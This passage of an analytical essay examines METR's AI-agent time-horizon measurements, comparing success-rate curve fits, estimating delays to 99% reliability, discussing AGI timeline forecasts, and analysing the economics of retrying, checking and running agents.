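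## What the model implies for reliability and timelines

Kwa pointed out in his January note for METR that some jobs, where failures are harmful or hard to spot, are worth giving to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Nobody has measured the length of tasks that agents can complete this reliably. Estimates come from extending a success curve well beyond the data, so they depend heavily on the choice of curve.

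### How far the curves part

In METR's original figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of about 60 minutes and a T80 of about 15 minutes. A log-logistic curve passes through both points if β is 1, and a Weibull curve does if k is about 0.82. An exponential curve has only one parameter, so one fitted to this T50 does not match the T80.

| | Log-logistic | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| T90 | 6 min 40 s | 6 min | 9 min 7 s |
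| T99 | 36 s | 20 s | 52 s |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 11% | 2% | 0.4% |

The exponential is the most optimistic of the three about short tasks and the most pessimistic about long ones.

In his retraction, Ord reports a bigger gap at 99% reliability, with the Weibull's T99 a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Curves that agreed at both T50 and T80 would differ that much at T99 only if k were about 0.16, far below Hamilton's estimates. The two fits Ord compared must therefore also disagree at T50 or T80, where METR has data. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

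In March 2026 the statistician Alex Barry tested the choice of curve for METR by fitting eleven alternatives. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed T50 by a factor of about 1.5 and T80 by a factor of 2. The Weibull predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's curve. Barry then tried to correct for errors in the human times by adding more error, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero error. The correction is very uncertain, but it brought the curves' horizon estimates closer together. Opus 4.6's corrected T50 was 7 hours 38 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 6 hours 49 minutes on the Weibull, and the T80s were two minutes apart.

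Barry thought the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. Excluding METR's published tasks cut Opus 4.6's T50 by 40%.

None of this establishes T99, which depends on rare failures at easy tasks. One of Barry's curves caps success at 99.5%, because people also fail trivial tasks about once per 100 or 200 attempts. For the agent in the table, that cap would halve the log-logistic T99 to 18 seconds and barely change T50. With a cap just below 99%, the agent would have no T99.

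Kwa estimated that measuring T99 would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR's whole 1.1 suite has 228. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row, so a perfect record on that many would be good evidence of 99% reliability. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's T99 would be zero.

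### From a horizon to a date

Suppose an agent completes eight-hour tasks half the time. If success curves keep their shape as agents improve, T99 is always the same fraction of T50, so it will reach eight hours once T50 has grown by a factor of T50/T99. In general, the delay before T_p reaches the length that T50 has now is

delay = doubling time × log2(T50/T_p)

Ord estimated how long after reaching 50% success on tasks of a given length AI agents would reach 80%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Using METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete, he rounded these delays to one, two, four and six years. With METR's recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, the delays would be roughly half as long.

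| Success rate | 7-month doubling, constant hazard | 3.6-month doubling, constant hazard | 3.6-month doubling, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 43 months | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 66 months | 34 months | 57 months |

With a Weibull curve, each delay equals the exponential model's delay divided by k, because T_p/T50 is the exponential's ratio raised to the power 1/k. Ord's retraction therefore lengthens the wait for a 99% horizon, even though it raises his model's success rates for tasks longer than T50.

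The formula fails if the curve changes shape. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, asked why Opus 4.6's T80 had fallen so far behind its T50 when the two had historically moved together. If curves keep getting flatter, the delay will grow with each new model. But part of Opus 4.6's gap came from failures on very easy tasks, and one agent isn't enough to establish a trend.

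### How much a stricter threshold matters for timelines

METR's trend is a common argument for expecting very capable AI within a few years, and a common objection is that an agent that fails half the time is not much use. That is true of any particular agent, but requiring a higher success rate only delays the forecast dates. The growth rate stays the same if the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape. Under constant hazard, requiring 99% success instead of 50% divides the horizon by 69, and at the recent pace agents would make up that factor in less than two years.

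Kwa's extrapolation of the older trend put T50 at one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If agents could do about a week's work in autumn 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, T50 will reach a month in spring 2027. T99 would reach a month in spring 2029 under constant hazard, or in mid-2030 with k = 0.6.

The definition of an 80% horizon can matter almost as much as the threshold. It could mean the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random, where unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. In a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes. The reanalysis also forecast when horizons would reach 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with AI that can take over coding entirely. Switching definitions moved that date by 1.7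 years if horizons grow exponentially and by 0.9 years if their growth accelerates. The delay formula gives a similar result of 18 months for a 22-fold gap and a four-month doubling time.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition and gives 42 minutes for the same model. Barry suspected that the five-minute figure was too low because the reanalysis treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

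The same reanalysis fitted four growth curves to the horizons. The curves matched past data about equally well but produced very different forecasts. Kwa expected the data back to 2019 to rule some of them out, but including the older models in the fit did not change the results much.

Errors in the human times threaten forecasts less. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would shift a forecast by about four months at the current pace. An error that grew with task length would be worse because it would change the doubling time. Giving harder tasks to stronger workers would have this effect, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did so. Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most long tasks have only estimated human times.

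Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which means the trend overstates agents' progress over that range. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then.

### Will horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would presumably have no limit on the length of its tasks. Doubling at a steady rate never makes a horizon infinite, so Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. If each took 5% less, they would take six years.

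Small differences in the assumed speed-up can therefore change forecasts a great deal. Kwa notes that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's timelines model, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling gets, can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That range is much wider than any delay in the table above, and METR has little data to narrow it.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, makes a different argument for faster growth. People also fail more often on long tasks, so requiring agents to reach a fixed success rate at every task length holds them to a higher standard than people meet. The alternative is to find the task length up to which an agent outperforms people.

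In Hamilton's Weibull curves, the task length up to which an agent outperforms humans can grow quickly. METR's human workers had a T50 of about an hour and a half and a k of 0.37. An agent with k = 0.6 and a T50 of 12 hours would outperform them on tasks of up to about 340 hours, and each doubling of its T50 would multiply that limit by about six. I wouldn't trust the 340-hour figure, because it is far beyond METR's longest task and relies on a human curve that includes many failures unrelated to the work. The post's author accepted that the horizons depend heavily on the human baseline, but found that a stronger baseline moved the date of human-level horizons only from early to late 2026.

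### Forecasts and work inside AI companies

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* gave a median estimate of three years to AGI, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November update shows no such slowdown yet. In early 2026 Cotra also raised a forecast, after concluding that agents would probably fail fewer than half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The reported horizon of about a work week supports that revision.

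Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. Naam used a composite index of benchmark scores to estimate METR's leading T80 at 26.7 hours for 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

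A 133-fold gap would take about two years to close at a 3.6-month doubling time. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, real work will fall further behind the benchmark instead of trailing it by a fixed delay. This slower growth is a stronger argument against short timelines than the 50% threshold is, though the evidence covers only a few months.

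Some of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 10% of the tasks at a company were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would roughly halve its T80 under constant hazard. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% at any task length.

Ord has drawn narrower conclusions. His 2025 essay estimates the delays between thresholds, but neither it nor his retraction gives a date for AGI. He has predicted that practical use of agents will fall increasingly far behind METR's trend, but he attributes this to the cost of running them.

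### Checking and retrying

The amount of work needed for one success depends on how many attempts the agent makes. Under constant hazard, an agent completes a task four half-lives long once in 16 tries on average. Each try covers four half-lives of work, so one success takes an average of 64 half-lives of work. If a reliable check follows each half-life and the agent redoes only the part it got wrong, each part takes two tries on average and the whole task takes eight half-lives of work.

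A task of n half-lives takes an expected total of n × 2^n half-lives without checks and 2n with a check after every half-life. Checking more often reduces the total until the added checking time outweighs the work saved. If each check took a tenth of a half-life, the best interval would be about a third of a half-life, and a task of four half-lives would take about 6.5 half-lives, compared with 8.8 when checking after every half-life.

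The figure of 64 is correct only if each failed try runs to the end. Stopping every try the moment it went wrong would reduce the total to about 22 half-lives, even without saving any finished work.

Retries help less when an agent keeps failing for the same reason. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying those tasks would probably add little. Trying a different model or giving the agent a hint might help more than running it again.

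The checks also have to be accurate. If a check missed one failure in ten, a finished four-part task would be correct only 68% of the time. Much real work has no program to check it, and checking it by hand can take nearly as long as doing it.

Splitting a task among several agents does not have the same benefit as checking it. *On economics of A(S)I agents* argues that splitting is worse than letting one agent retry, because hazard falls during a task and every new agent starts at the high initial rate. With a within-task k of 0.6, one agent would complete a task four times as long as its T50 20% of the time, while four agents doing a quarter each would all succeed only 6% of the time.

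For the strongest agents, though, the repeated runs point to a rising hazard within tasks, which would favour the four agents. Even if the hazard falls, splitting can be worthwhile when each quarter is checked. The single agent would then need about 20 T50s of work per success. With checks, the four agents would need eight, because each quarter has length T50 and an agent has a 50% chance at that length whatever its k.

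### What agents cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) calculated an hourly cost for agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a human needs for it. He used a METR chart showing how an agent's T50 rises with its budget for each task. At their cheapest, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the top of its range, o3 cost $350 an hour.

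Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, so Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The sample was small, and he warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be too high because METR had estimated them from the older o1.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting* (2026) disputes both the level and the trend of costs. It calculates the cost of individual successful runs and finds that at T50 leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no rise as models improved. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost left the doubling time at around three months. Doubling times for 80% horizons were about the same, which is some evidence that success curves have kept their shape.

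The two analyses differ mainly in how they count long tasks. An agent's T50 on Ord's chart depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than T50, so the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for those tasks. Ord divided this limit by T50, which makes an hour of work look more expensive than it is. GPT-5's successes at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, but its T50 on Ord's chart reaches that range only with a limit of more than $10.

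The reply's method is better for estimating the cost of a typical success. Its estimate of 3% of a person's cost is still somewhat low, because it counts only successful runs, which tend to be cheap. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success at T50, where half of runs fail, would be about 6%.

Using an agent for longer tasks can still cost more than hiring a person. *Agent economics*, a forum post, combines Ord's half-life with running costs and finds that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while a person's cost rises in proportion to it. If one attempt costs a fraction c of what a person would charge, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to log2(1/c) half-lives long. When c is 3%, that limit is about five half-lives. Halving the cost of an attempt extends the limit by one half-life, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the maximum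 task length.

According to the post, the economics will therefore depend on longer half-lives, which will in turn depend on a breakthrough in continual learning. Some people think that breakthrough is 5 to 20 years away. But METR's measured time horizons have grown from about an hour to about a work week since early 2025, so progress seems to be continuing without it.

Reliable checks would remove the limit. With a free check after each half-life, the agent would cost about 6% as much as a person, however long the task. In practice, people would have to do much of the checking and fix the agent's mistakes. Kwa expects that as horizons lengthen, agents will need help less often but fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work.
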